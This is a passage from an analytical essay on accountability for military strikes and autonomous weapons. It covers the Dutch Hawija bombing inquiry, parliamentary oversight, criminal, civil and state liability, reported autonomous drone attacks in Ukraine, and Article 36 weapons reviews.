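Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, the defence minister in 2015, recalled that in June of that year she told the foreign minister, and probably the prime minister, Mark Rutte, about the strike, without sounding alarmed. Neither man remembered such a conversation, though Rutte did not rule it out. The committee of officials that coordinates missions between ministries did not discuss the strike again for almost a year after 4 June 2015.

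Because of the silence, MPs had to judge an extension of the mission without knowing about its deadliest result so far. The mission was extended on 19 June 2015, ten days after the minister's briefing, according to an MP quoted in the Tweede Kamer's *Bericht dat de minister-president geïnformeerd zou zijn over de 70 burgerdoden* (2019), the record of a debate.

The official accounts differ on when the ministry finished its own inquiry. According to the letter of 2019, it finished the inquiry and told the other ministries on 26 May 2016. The answers of 2020 cite that letter but give 26 May 2017, six days before the confidential briefing. The earlier date is more plausible, because officials were already planning in August 2016 to brief MPs on the inquiry. If it is correct, the ministry had known its conclusion for a year when it first shared it with MPs at the confidential briefing.

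The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC identified the strike in October 2019, and the minister's letter followed on 4 November. Their reporting may not have been the only reason for the letter, because the minister also used it to respond to several MPs' proposals for greater openness. The minister had promised that response in May and postponed it in September, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's earlier *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2019). Hennis-Plasschaert had left office by then, and Ank Bijleveld, defence minister since October 2017, took responsibility for the incorrect information and apologised. Rutte, still prime minister, denied any attempt at a cover-up, according to DutchNews.nl's *There was no cover up over Iraq casualties, prime minister tells MPs* (2019).

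Even then, MPs were given incorrect information. In December 2019, Bijleveld told them that the figures in an American defence report did not include the roughly 70 Hawija casualties. She was reading out a reply from US Central Command, and she acknowledged the following March that it was wrong. Only weeks earlier, the ministry had learned from an MP's written question that the Americans had a review from April 2018 with an estimate of civilian casualties.

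### The Sorgdrager commission

The House passed a motion calling for an independent inquiry, and Bijleveld set up the Sorgdrager commission in 2020. Its members were independent, but it was not a parliamentary inquiry, since the minister appointed it and her ministry supplied much of the evidence. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) announced that the minister had received the report on 27 January 2025 and shared its findings with the House that day.

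The commission traced at least 70 civilian casualties to the large quantity of explosives that the intelligence services had missed. The peace organisation PAX, which did its own research in Hawija, counts at least 85 civilian deaths. The commission found that the commander of the operation had knowingly taken a risk because he considered the factory an important target. The Dutch had relied entirely on American intelligence, and the team they sent to the coalition's air operations centre was too weak to assess it. But as a precaution, the Dutch officers with the power to block a strike had asked the Americans to move the attack from nine in the evening to just before midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets. The commission left the question of lawfulness to the courts.

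The commission severely criticised ministers. Hennis-Plasschaert had given parliament incorrect and incomplete information about the type of missions, the process behind weapon use and the number of civilian casualties, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The commission also concluded that the government had misinformed the House "time and again". An MP quoted in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de commissie-Sorgdrager naar de Nederlandse wapeninzet* (2025) said the commission had found that the government did so knowingly, but the government's quotation of that conclusion doesn't include the word "knowingly". The difference matters because lying to parliament calls for a different remedy from passing on a mistake.

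After the ministry found the missing video, the commission reopened its work. In an addendum of January 2026, it concluded that the ministry had obstructed democratic scrutiny to an unacceptable degree. On 9 June 2015, officials had shown the minister a video compilation of the strike. The commission thought it must have been clear to everyone present that it was extremely unlikely no civilians had died. It also thought the minister should have told the House this in confidence.

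The outsiders who examined the commander's conduct interpreted some of the same images differently. In the film from the morning after the strike, they saw the effects of a large explosion and people going about their normal lives, but nothing that specifically indicated civilian casualties. The disagreement is partly about the standard of proof. Although a pilot may reasonably leave an inference out of a form meant for observed facts, a minister who has seen a badly damaged neighbourhood should not assure parliament that no civilians were hurt.

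### What the government changed

The Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), published on 14 March 2025, formally responds to the commission's eight recommendations, which cover openness about missions, openness about civilian casualties, preparation, intelligence, investigations, a database of weapon use, compensation, and archives. None involves changing an aircraft or a bomb, which is reasonable because the failure lay in the intelligence and the way people used it.

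The change closest to the weapon's use is in who approves a strike. In 2015, a Dutch "red card holder" could block an attack but did not have to authorise it. By the second Dutch deployment, in 2018, a national approval authority had to approve every strike, with advice from specialists such as a pilot, a lawyer and an intelligence officer. The government promised to make such a team standard for relevant future missions. This procedure would be hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, because nobody knows the specific target when the weapon is launched. The team would instead have to approve the target criteria, the search area and the length of the search.

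Parliament was only partly responsible for that reform. The ministry had already strengthened its team at the air operations centre in July 2015, a month after the strike, which the government attributes to experience gained during the mission. The armed forces had therefore made two important corrections years before the commission reported. The commission then got the government to commit publicly to applying them to later missions, when new commanders might otherwise have forgotten them.

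The ministry must now also tell the House within a week of opening an internal inquiry and report the outcome within a month of finishing it. In the Hawija case, the ministry began its inquiry immediately after the strike, so under the one-week rule MPs would probably have learned of it before the answer of 23 June 2015.

The rule still leaves room for delay. The week starts only when the ministry opens an inquiry, and the preliminary examination before that only has to be finished as soon as possible. A ministry that wanted to avoid embarrassment could prolong the examination and still comply with the rule. In its addendum, the commission recommended telling parliament of suspicions immediately, and the minister replied by citing the existing rule. Yet the Dutch government had accepted in 2025 that MPs should have been told about Hawija as soon as the suspicion arose, before there was any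 certainty.

The ministry must deliver the after-action report within 72 hours, and it must warn the prosecutor earlier if it suspects civilian casualties and the report is late. It also promised to revise the form so that the prosecutor and senior officials learn more from it. The revision would be a good opportunity to add the software version and the location of the sensor records for autonomous weapons.

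The commission wanted the promised database to record the decision to strike, the choice of weapon and the result. Analysts could then notice if the same weapon had failed in similar circumstances on different missions. But the government promised only to look into adding this information to a new computer system. The government's existing database covers air operations, uses ten-year-old technology and is not available to the other branches of the armed forces.

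Compensation came too late. The Netherlands spent €4,424,855 on two projects for the community, which began in 2020 and included clearing rubble. In 2025 it argued that individual payments would be very difficult, because after ten years it was almost impossible to establish who had suffered what damage. According to NL Times, journalists from Investico, BOOS and De Groene Amsterdammer disputed this and reported that plenty of data existed, some of which people had repeatedly offered to the government. Even if the government is right about the data, it is partly responsible for the problem, because it waited more than four years before naming the town.

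### Scheduled reports

Most of these disclosures depended on somebody suspecting that something had gone wrong. Scheduled reports arrive anyway, and MPs can compare one year with the next. Dutch MPs receive an Article 100 letter before a mission, progress reports during it and an evaluation afterwards. Motions from the House also led to a system for monitoring ongoing missions against their original goals.

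The progress report of April 2018 shows how little such a document may reveal. It disclosed that the prosecutor had examined four cases of possible civilian casualties, but gave no places, dates or numbers. MPs therefore could not tell that one case involved a destroyed neighbourhood, or compare the ministry's account with what journalists, the United Nations or aid organisations had already published about Hawija.

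The government has since added detail to the schedule. Since 2022, Article 100 letters have included a section on the risk of civilian casualties, and in 2025 the government promised to use them to explain any risks from relying on other countries' intelligence as well. The ministry now has to consider before, during and after a mission, and again a year after it ends, whether it can release more about its use of weapons. It also agreed to report at least once a year on claims of civilian casualties that did not lead to an internal inquiry. This report may be the most valuable addition, because it lets MPs question the cases that the ministry dismissed.

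In 2023, the ministry published detailed data on the Dutch air campaign, in which Dutch aircraft flew about 3,000 missions and used weapons more than 2,100 times. Outsiders can use the data to check whether Dutch aircraft were active at a particular place and time, but it came out more than four years after the last mission. In a delay that long, the manufacturer of an autonomous weapon might replace the software several times, and an analysis of the old version's mistakes would be useful only if the new version made the same mistakes.

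MPs also can't learn much about an autonomous weapon's errors from counts of missions and weapons. They would need to know how often it attacked something other than what its users intended, how many of its attacks nobody had been able to check, and what had changed in the software since the previous report. Without the second figure, they couldn't tell whether a ministry with no troops on the ground, as at Hawija, reported few mistakes because it had made few or because it had few ways to discover them.

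### Whether voters would respond

Even a well-informed parliament has little reason to spend time on a weapon if voters do not care about its mistakes. Survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers, suggest that voters may care.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study with a large sample of Americans, reports in its abstract that support for autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone people believed them to be compared with human-operated weapons. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann then ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the information about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* People in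 all four countries reacted similarly to the information about risk, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

James Igoe Walsh studied remotely operated weapons in an earlier set of experiments. In the book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, he and a co-author conclude that combat drones have had important but nuanced effects on Americans' support for using force.

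These studies measure support for weapons or the use of force, not blame for a particular death. A voter might oppose an error-prone drone in principle and still accept a minister's explanation that the software was at fault. The results still matter for political accountability because they suggest that voters would use information about errors if they had it. Dutch voters could not do so at the general election of March 2017 because they did not yet know about Hawija. MPs received their confidential briefing in June.

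### Secrecy and technical complexity

The strongest reason to doubt parliamentary oversight is that parliaments may be unable to judge a secret and complicated weapon. Dutch ministers had real reasons for secrecy in 2015. Islamic State had burned a captured Jordanian pilot alive, and the Dutch ministry had advised its personnel not to wear uniform in public after a threat from a Dutch jihadist. The government argued that publishing the exact date and place of a Dutch strike during the campaign could endanger its forces or the public at home.

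That argument justifies withholding details from the public, but not giving parliament an incorrect answer. On 5 June 2015 the Pentagon had publicly acknowledged the Hawija strike, so the main secret was that the aircraft were Dutch. The minister could have told MPs this in confidence, as the commission later said she should have. She could also have answered the 23 June question by saying that she could not discuss civilian casualties while investigations continued.

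Confidential briefings are the most practical remedy for secrecy, though they weaken the connection between MPs and voters. MPs who learn of a fault in confidence can question the minister and perhaps hold up money for the weapon, but they cannot easily explain to the public why they are doing so. An official public summary with the sensitive details removed would help, preferably with someone outside the ministry deciding what to remove. Under the current Dutch arrangement, the ministry itself assesses whether it can release more information, so it controls what its overseers see.

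Information that an ally has classified is harder to obtain. The United States had classified the Central Command reports on Hawija, so the Netherlands could not publish them on its own authority. The Dutch government refused to join coalitions only on the condition that partners share such information, because this would rule out almost every mission. A country that buys an autonomous weapon has more leverage than a small coalition partner, since it can negotiate access to the weapon's records before it pays. But if the country depends on an ally's targeting software or data, its minister may again have to give answers that the ministry cannot check.

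Technical complexity was a minor problem in the Hawija case, because MPs could ask how many people had died without understanding aircraft engineering. With an autonomous weapon, they might have to ask whether a recognition threshold applied to each person or to a group, and judge whether the answer made sense. Few MPs could do this without help. Technical staff with security clearance could prepare the questions, and the inspectors and auditors who examine the weapon could explain their findings to the committee in confidence.

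The Dutch review committee for the intelligence and security services (CTIVD) is independent and has access to secrets, but the minister told MPs in 2020 that it has no role in investigating or assessing the use of force by Dutch units on missions. Parliament could create a similar body for weapons, with engineers among its members and the right to inspect software and mission data. This body would have to get its evidence directly from the archives and the manufacturer. The ministry told the Sorgdrager commission, which was also independent, that a video had been overwritten, and the commission believed this for more than two years.

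## Legal accountability: criminal courts, civil claims and state responsibility

A parliament can press a minister to explain an attack, but it cannot convict an officer or award damages to a bereaved family, as courts can. However, judges decide only the cases brought to them. If a prosecutor charges a drone operator, the court will rule on that operator's guilt and may never need to find out why the software mistook a farm tool for a rifle.

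Three kinds of case could follow an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon.

| Route | Who can start a case | What they must prove | What the court can order | Reach into the weapon's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial of an operator, commander or developer | A national or international prosecutor | A crime, usually including intent | Punishment, mainly prison | None directly |
| Civil claim against a state or manufacturer | Victims or their families | Harm, its cause, and usually carelessness or a defect | Mainly compensation | Indirect, by making faults expensive |
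| Claim of state responsibility | Usually another state | A breach of international law by the state | Compensation, an end to the breach, commitments about the future | Direct, if a commitment covers the weapon |

Accounts of how courts would handle cases involving autonomous weapons are largely predictions. Bo wrote in 2025, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, that no prosecutor had yet brought a case over war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems.

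### The problem of intent

Suppose a drone mistakes a goatherd for an enemy fighter and kills him. To convict the operator of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove an act, a guilty state of mind, and a causal link between the act and the death.

Whether the attack was the operator's act is also open to dispute. The operator launched a drone on patrol, and the drone attacked the goatherd an hour later. Bo cites the criminal lawyer Paola Gaeta, who considers it unclear whether an attack caused by a system failure counts as the user's act.

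The state of mind is usually the greatest obstacle. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires both intent and knowledge, as Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, explains. The operator could have had any of these attitudes to the goatherd's death:

- The operator wanted to kill the goatherd. This is intent in the ordinary sense.
- The operator did not want the death but knew it would happen, because the drone fires at anyone carrying a stick. Awareness of a practically certain result is also enough.
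- The operator realised that the drone might kill a goatherd and accepted the risk. Lawyers call this *dolus eventualis*, and it is close to recklessness. According to Zamani, the ICC declined in the Katanga case to extend criminal liability this far.
- The operator never thought about it. This is negligence at most.

An operator who launches a tested weapon against a real enemy will probably have accepted a small risk or not thought about it. The International Criminal Court would then have to acquit, even if taking the risk was unreasonable.

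Other courts might be stricter. *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021) reports an argument that the law applied by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia covers people who foresee and accept the risk of attacking civilians. If so, the same launch could be a crime before one court but not another.

Even reliable statistics on a weapon's mistakes might not prove that a commander knew it would attack civilians. Suppose tests show that a drone attacks a civilian by mistake in 1% of its attacks. In 500 independent attacks, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A commander who plans that campaign can be almost certain that the drone will attack civilians, but the chance in any particular attack is only 1%. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) interprets international criminal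 law as requiring intent tied to a specific attack. On that reading, a prosecutor would have to consider each attack separately and could not rely on the near-certainty of a mistake across the campaign. A prosecutor could try to treat the decision to use the drone 500 times as the criminal act, but no court has had to decide whether the law allows this.

Causation is also hard to establish because many things can happen between a decision and a death. For example, a contractor might label the training images badly, a tester might miss the effect, and an officer might then send the drone to a region full of shepherds. Bo expects courts to ask what each person could have foreseen. She adds that this test may be impossible to apply with some kinds of machine learning, because nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its result.

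Bo thinks that prosecutors will have to rely more on omissions and on knowledge of risk. If people mainly supervise weapons, their typical failure will be not stopping an attack. This approach would suit a drone with a working abort command. If nobody can stop a weapon after launch, prosecutors would have to look for an earlier omission, such as a commander's failure to restrict the search area.

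Courts could punish the wrong person. Bo describes research on aviation accidents that found people kept blaming the pilot even as automation took over more of the flying. A drone operator may likewise be the easiest person to identify but have the least influence on the result. If courts begin to accept recklessness as a basis for criminal liability, they should look first at whoever decided to field the weapon despite its known error rate.

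### Commanders and developers

Prosecutors can sometimes charge a commander for subordinates' crimes. The doctrine of command responsibility goes back to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. Under the Rome Statute, according to Zamani, the prosecutor must show that the commander was the perpetrators' superior, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

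The doctrine of command responsibility applies to human subordinates, whom a commander can threaten with punishment or send for retraining. A commander can do neither to a drone, so the human operator fits the role of subordinate better. But the problem of intent still arises. If the operator lacked intent and therefore committed no crime, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an article by the researcher Gerald Mako, is inconsistent about command responsibility. Mako writes that the doctrine fails for weapons that operate independently, then recommends it as a key mechanism against commanders who deploy a weapon with serious, foreseeable defects. That recommendation makes more sense as liability for the commander's own decision to deploy the weapon. Boutin cites a similar argument that activating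 an unpredictable weapon could be reckless. Recklessness would not be enough for such liability at the ICC, however.

Training could make a commander's knowledge easier to prove. Jonathan Kwik, whose work Zamani cites, recommends rigorous technical training so that commanders understand a system's particular limitations, not just that something could go wrong. A commander who was taught that a drone confuses shepherds' staffs with rifles, and then sent it over grazing land, would find it hard to claim ignorance of the risk. If that training drew on the findings of an earlier inquiry, those findings would help a prosecutor prove what the commander knew before the next incident, even if nobody had corrected the software.

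Zamani thinks that Devitt's advance control directives, in which commanders record their intentions before an attack, would also leave useful evidence. But he points out that they depend on a machine-learning system interpreting the instructions reliably in unpredictable surroundings, which nobody has shown it can do. A directive to spare shepherds proves that the commander meant well, but not that it was reasonable to rely on the drone to follow it.

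Boutin argues that developers' criminal liability depends on intention. A programmer who deliberately makes a weapon violate the laws of war could certainly be criminally liable. But most unlawful attacks would result from a combination of design choices, human mistakes and battlefield circumstances. Boutin thinks that prosecuting a distant programmer for these would probably be scapegoating, and prefers civil liability under national law. Gaeta suggests that officials who check a weapon's legality before it is fielded could also be criminally responsible for a serious failure, if the duty to carry out this check binds individuals as well as states. Such a charge would address the weapon's design more directly than any charge against an operator, but it depends on a novel reading of a duty that treaties impose on states.

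Several scholars want to extend criminal law further. Zamani summarises Gaeta's proposal to treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary, like a courier who does not know that the parcel contains a bomb. The person who deployed the weapon would be liable if they had enough control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely result. Alice Giannini would let systemic indifference to civilian harm in a weapon's design or supervision stand in for intent. Gabriel Hallevy would treat some AI systems as capable of criminal liability themselves, as companies are in some legal systems. Hallevy's idea would do little for victims or for the next version of the weapon, because a drone, unlike a company, cannot pay a fine or reform its own procedures.

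Even a successful prosecution has a limited effect on the weapon, because the sentence applies to a person. The trial may produce valuable evidence about the software, but the defendants have good reason not to volunteer any. Dutch defence personnel must answer truthfully in an internal inquiry, whereas a suspect in a criminal case can usually remain silent. The threat of prison may therefore make it harder for engineers to find out what went wrong.

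### Heller, Bo and the gap that already exists

In a 2023 article, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued that people exaggerate how much autonomous weapons would add to this problem. A soldier who destroys a car because he mistakes it for an enemy tank is not a war criminal, and neither is one who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Courts already leave such deaths unpunished, so Heller thinks the accountability gap for autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the one for human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller, because machines would not be affected by fear, anger or the biases that make soldiers misidentify targets.

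Whether the gap is larger depends on how one measures it. Suppose human soldiers wrongly attack civilians ten times in 1,000 attacks, and courts could convict somebody for two of those ten. An autonomous weapon makes four such mistakes in the same number of attacks, but nobody is criminally responsible for any of them. The number of unpunished mistakes falls from eight to four, while their share rises from 80% to 100%. Heller's argument is persuasive if the aim is to reduce the number of victims without justice, but less so if each victim has a claim to an answer from somebody.

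Bo accepts that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. Armies can use the word "mistake" to hide faults in how they choose targets. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility disappears in a conventional strike. The analyst thinks the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate of casualties, the commander thinks the intelligence was sound, and everyone can blame information that somebody else supplied. If software is added, they can blame that too.

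She also disputes the comparison between humans and machines. Armed forces mostly plan to combine the two, and many errors will therefore involve both. Programmers' assumptions influence what the software recommends, and the recommendation influences the officer. For example, the Israeli system Lavender nominated people as targets in Gaza. An anonymous source told the magazine +972 that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. This account cannot establish how every officer worked, but if it is accurate, it would be misleading to attribute a wrongful strike to human or machine error alone.

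Heller's expectation of greater accuracy is also hard to test. Bo notes that states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Many states also recognise that it is difficult to train a system to identify people who are wounded or surrendering.

These objections weaken Heller's optimism, but without a benchmark for human error, nobody can show that machines would do worse either. Bo is more convincing on what to do about the existing gap. If a court cannot convict anyone for a soldier's honest mistake, that is a reason to seek another remedy for victims of both soldiers' and machines' mistakes, rather than to accept a second group without one. She does not settle what that remedy should be. She asks lawyers to reconsider act, intent and causation for groups made up of people and machines, but does not say what a prosecutor would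 have to prove under the new rules.

### Civil claims and "war torts"

Victims can bring a civil claim without waiting for a prosecutor. The goatherd's family could seek compensation from the state that launched the drone or the company that supplied it, and would not have to show that anybody intended a crime.

State immunity may end a claim against the state before a court hears any evidence. Mako points out that if the case goes ahead, the system's architecture and training data may be secret. The family would then have to prove that someone was careless without seeing the records of what the drone detected and why it fired.

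Manufacturers do not generally have a state's immunity, and Boutin expects claims against them to go mainly to national courts under private law. But it may be difficult to establish who is at fault for a defect. In Verdiesen's example, a drone fired because three people's average recognition score reached 99%. The family could argue that any competent engineer would have applied the threshold to each person. The company could answer that the defence ministry approved the formula, and the ministry could answer that it relied on the company's expertise. The contract and test records might settle the dispute, but the company and the ministry would have commercial or military reasons to keep them secret.

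Strict liability would avoid that dispute. It makes the liable party pay for the harm regardless of fault, as sometimes happens with very dangerous activities. Boutin thinks it is well suited to malfunctions and accidents and would encourage higher standards during development. States would need a new treaty to accept such liability under international law. National legislators could impose it on companies, though Boutin wants them to balance accountability against innovation.

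The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", a form of liability for harm in war that does not depend on criminal fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award compensation. In her 2022 article, which Bo quotes, Crootof writes that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap". She also argues that errors in equipment, data, communication and human judgement compound one another. That is a good reason to separate compensation from guilt. After a series of small errors like the one Dickinson describes, a criminal court may rightly acquit everyone involved, but the state that sent them to fight should still compensate the victim's family.

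Liability without fault may not help engineers repair the weapon, because the family has to prove only that the drone killed their relative, and the court can award compensation without finding out why. The state may then investigate to avoid paying again, but only if the payments are large enough. If each wrongful death cost a ministry €100,000 and correcting the software cost €50 million, the correction would pay for itself only if it prevented at least 500 deaths. A war torts system would do more to improve the weapon's design if the state also had to disclose the cause of each accident to engineers who could correct it.

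### What one state can demand of another

State responsibility concerns the state as a whole, so the claimant does not have to identify a guilty individual. The claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breached an international obligation. Another state usually has to bring the claim, and an international court can generally hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

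Scholars disagree about how hard it is to attribute an autonomous weapon's behaviour to a state. Mako thinks attribution is hard when the weapon behaves unpredictably and without specific human direction. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, argues that a state answers for its armed forces even if a machine carries out the attack. Boutin sees the operator's limited control as the main difficulty, but thinks the ordinary rules of attribution can arguably cover a weapon under human supervision. Kuwali's position seems the most sensible. Soldiers launch the weapon as part of their work, and a state should not be able to disown an attack because it chose a weapon its soldiers cannot control.

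It is often harder to determine whether the state broke a rule. A civilian's death alone does not prove a violation, since the laws of war allow some accidental harm. Kuwali would examine whether the state had checked the weapon's legality, whether people supervised it, and whether the state used it within predictable limits. A court asking these questions would focus on the preparation for the attack rather than its last seconds.

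States must respect the laws of war and ensure respect for them, which Boutin takes to include a duty to design and train military AI in line with those laws. A state that buys a weapon must verify that the supplier did the same. Since state responsibility does not require damage, a state could in principle be responsible for a badly designed weapon before it had killed anyone. In practice, another state would seldom know enough about a secret weapon to bring such a claim before an accident.

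A state that has broken international law may owe compensation, and it must stop any continuing violation. The injured state can also seek a guarantee of non-repetition, a commitment to take steps to prevent the same violation from happening again. Of all the legal remedies, this one can most directly change the weapon's design. After the attack based on an average score, for example, the guarantee could require the state to apply the 99% threshold to each person, test the new software on large crowds, and keep the drone grounded until independent engineers had confirmed the correction.

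Boutin, Kuwali and Mako discuss state responsibility but do not consider this remedy. Judges ordering it could describe the result they wanted, but would need experts to assess whether a change to the code achieved it. The state would probably object to letting foreign engineers inspect its software, and might offer a general promise to be more careful. Such a promise would be of little use unless it included a specific change and a way to check it.

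A new treaty could define these duties in advance. States were due to decide at a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026 whether to negotiate one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the experts' report prepared for the meeting a good start, but points out that it assigns no responsibility to technology companies. He wants enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. Mako considers a binding agreement very unlikely because the major powers oppose one.

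### The reported swarm near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that autonomous drones had already killed Russian soldiers. He said a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, on the Ukrainian news site Главком, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy. The operators had no video and could not intervene.

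The date of the test is uncertain, but the best estimate is 2024. Several accounts agree on that year, though they all derive from one man's recollection. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the *New Scientist* report to 10 June 2026 and places the test "two years ago", which points to 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) also gives 2024. But Главком reports that the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

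The deaths are also unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, according to another Ukrainian report, Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*. There is no video of the attack. The unit sent piloted drones afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Later accounts changed this to two dead soldiers, or at least two. Piloted drones could film bodies and a wrecked truck, but on an active front that would not prove which weapon had hit them. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the subject, because he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which qualifies his account with "if true".

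If the account is accurate, it does not by itself describe a war crime, because enemy soldiers and military trucks are normally lawful targets and no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. The instruction is more troubling. Kokhanovskyy said of the drone that "everything it sees will be killed", and an order to destroy everything in an area would include any medic, civilian or soldier trying to surrender. An attack that could not spare such people might be unlawful even if none of them happened to be there.

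Intent would be easier to prove here than in the goatherd example, because an officer who knows that a drone will attack every person in an area cannot easily claim to be surprised when it does. But a prosecutor would need the orders and the software, because a manufacturer's boast about a test he did not attend is poor evidence of what the drones could distinguish.

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. None of these reports establishes whether that rule applied at the time or whether the unit was exempt, and none mentions an investigation. The officials at the press event also said the government was discussing looser restrictions with defence companies.

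### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are much better documented. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the city, and an explosion killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

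The drone's autonomy is an inference, based partly on its missing antenna and onboard Nvidia computer. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises further evidence, which *The New York Times* reported in August. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian officials said the computer's contents were unencrypted, so experts could see stored images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

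Outsiders have checked only part of this. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones of the same kind, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were its Jetson Orin model. The newspaper's report does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence that no operator was steering is fairly strong, but the account of what the software was looking for comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war.

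The details in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) suggest that the drone did not select its victims, although the title could imply that it did. Operators had reportedly directed it to a gas station, where it was supposed to find propane tanks by itself. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded close to the three people. If this account is correct, the software chose a tank and the deaths resulted from a navigation failure.

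Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. That is a serious difficulty for a charge based on the deaths, but a prosecutor might not need to prove that anyone meant to kill these three people. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is itself a war crime, and somebody apparently chose to attack a gas station and programmed the drone to fly there before the software made any decision.

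The prosecutor would still have to identify the people who programmed the drone and show that they knew the station was civilian. The programmers might claim that the station supplied fuel to the Ukrainian army. If a court accepted that, it would have to consider whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive, and what the operators knew about the drone's reliability would matter again. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If earlier drones had crashed into buildings and their operators had reported it, the people who ordered the July attack would find it harder to call the accident unforeseeable.

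A civil claim against Nvidia would be weak. The Jetson Orin is a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it does not sell the product in Russia and cannot track every resold device. The families would have to show why the maker of a general-purpose component should pay for what someone else built with it. Even if they won, Nvidia could only tighten its sales controls, since it did not decide what the drone would attack.

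If Ukraine found a court with jurisdiction, it could also hold Russia responsible as a state without identifying the programmers. It could ask for compensation and a guarantee that Russia would stop using this software over cities. But while the war continues, Russia would have little reason to give such a guarantee, and Ukraine would have no way to check that Russia was keeping it.

Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a criminal case, though Ukrainian investigators have examined the drone in technical detail. Because its computer was unencrypted, they may have learned more about its target categories than a court could normally expect to. But they cannot make the Russian engineers correct the navigation. Ukraine, as the country under attack, is best placed to act on the findings because it can screen or disguise the objects that the drones are trained to recognise.

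## Weapons review as the point where findings enter the next design

A court can convict an officer or award compensation without anyone changing the weapon. Lawyers who review weapons for a defence ministry can influence the design more directly, because they give their opinion before troops receive the weapon. If they knew why an earlier version had killed a civilian, they could object to the next version until engineers corrected the fault. Verdiesen therefore wants courts, parliaments, auditors and military supervisors to send their findings to the committee that carries out this legal review.

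### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The same duty applies to new means and methods of warfare.

The duty starts when a weapon is still being studied, and it also covers purchases. A country that buys a drone abroad has to examine it even if the manufacturer's government has already done so. The two governments may reach different conclusions because each applies the treaties it has joined. The words "some or all circumstances" also allow for a mixed result. Lawyers might find that a drone could lawfully attack tanks in an empty desert but not lorries in a town, where it could not tell civilian ones from military ones.

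Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. It does not specify who should sit on a review committee, what evidence its members should see or whether the state should publish the result. It also does not require states to consider what an inquiry found about an earlier weapon.

Few states appear to have a regular procedure for reviewing weapons. More than 170 have joined the protocol, but by the late 2010s researchers had identified only about 20 that systematically reviewed their weapons. The true number may be higher, since a state can review weapons without disclosing it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

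### From request to decision

Suppose the Dutch defence ministry wants to buy the drone from Verdiesen's scenario, which protects soldiers while they clear a road of bombs. The office responsible for the purchase asks for a legal review, and should do so before signing the contract, while it can still change the requirements cheaply. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) briefing listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) places legal reviews in the procurement phase, when officials also specify how people will interact with the weapon and check that it works.

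Review committees typically combine lawyers with officers and technical specialists. For this drone, they would need the specification, the intended targets and places of use, the operators' instructions, and the formula that turns recognition scores into a decision to fire. They would also need the test results, with separate figures for people carrying farm tools and for groups of different sizes, because a single accuracy figure would not be enough.

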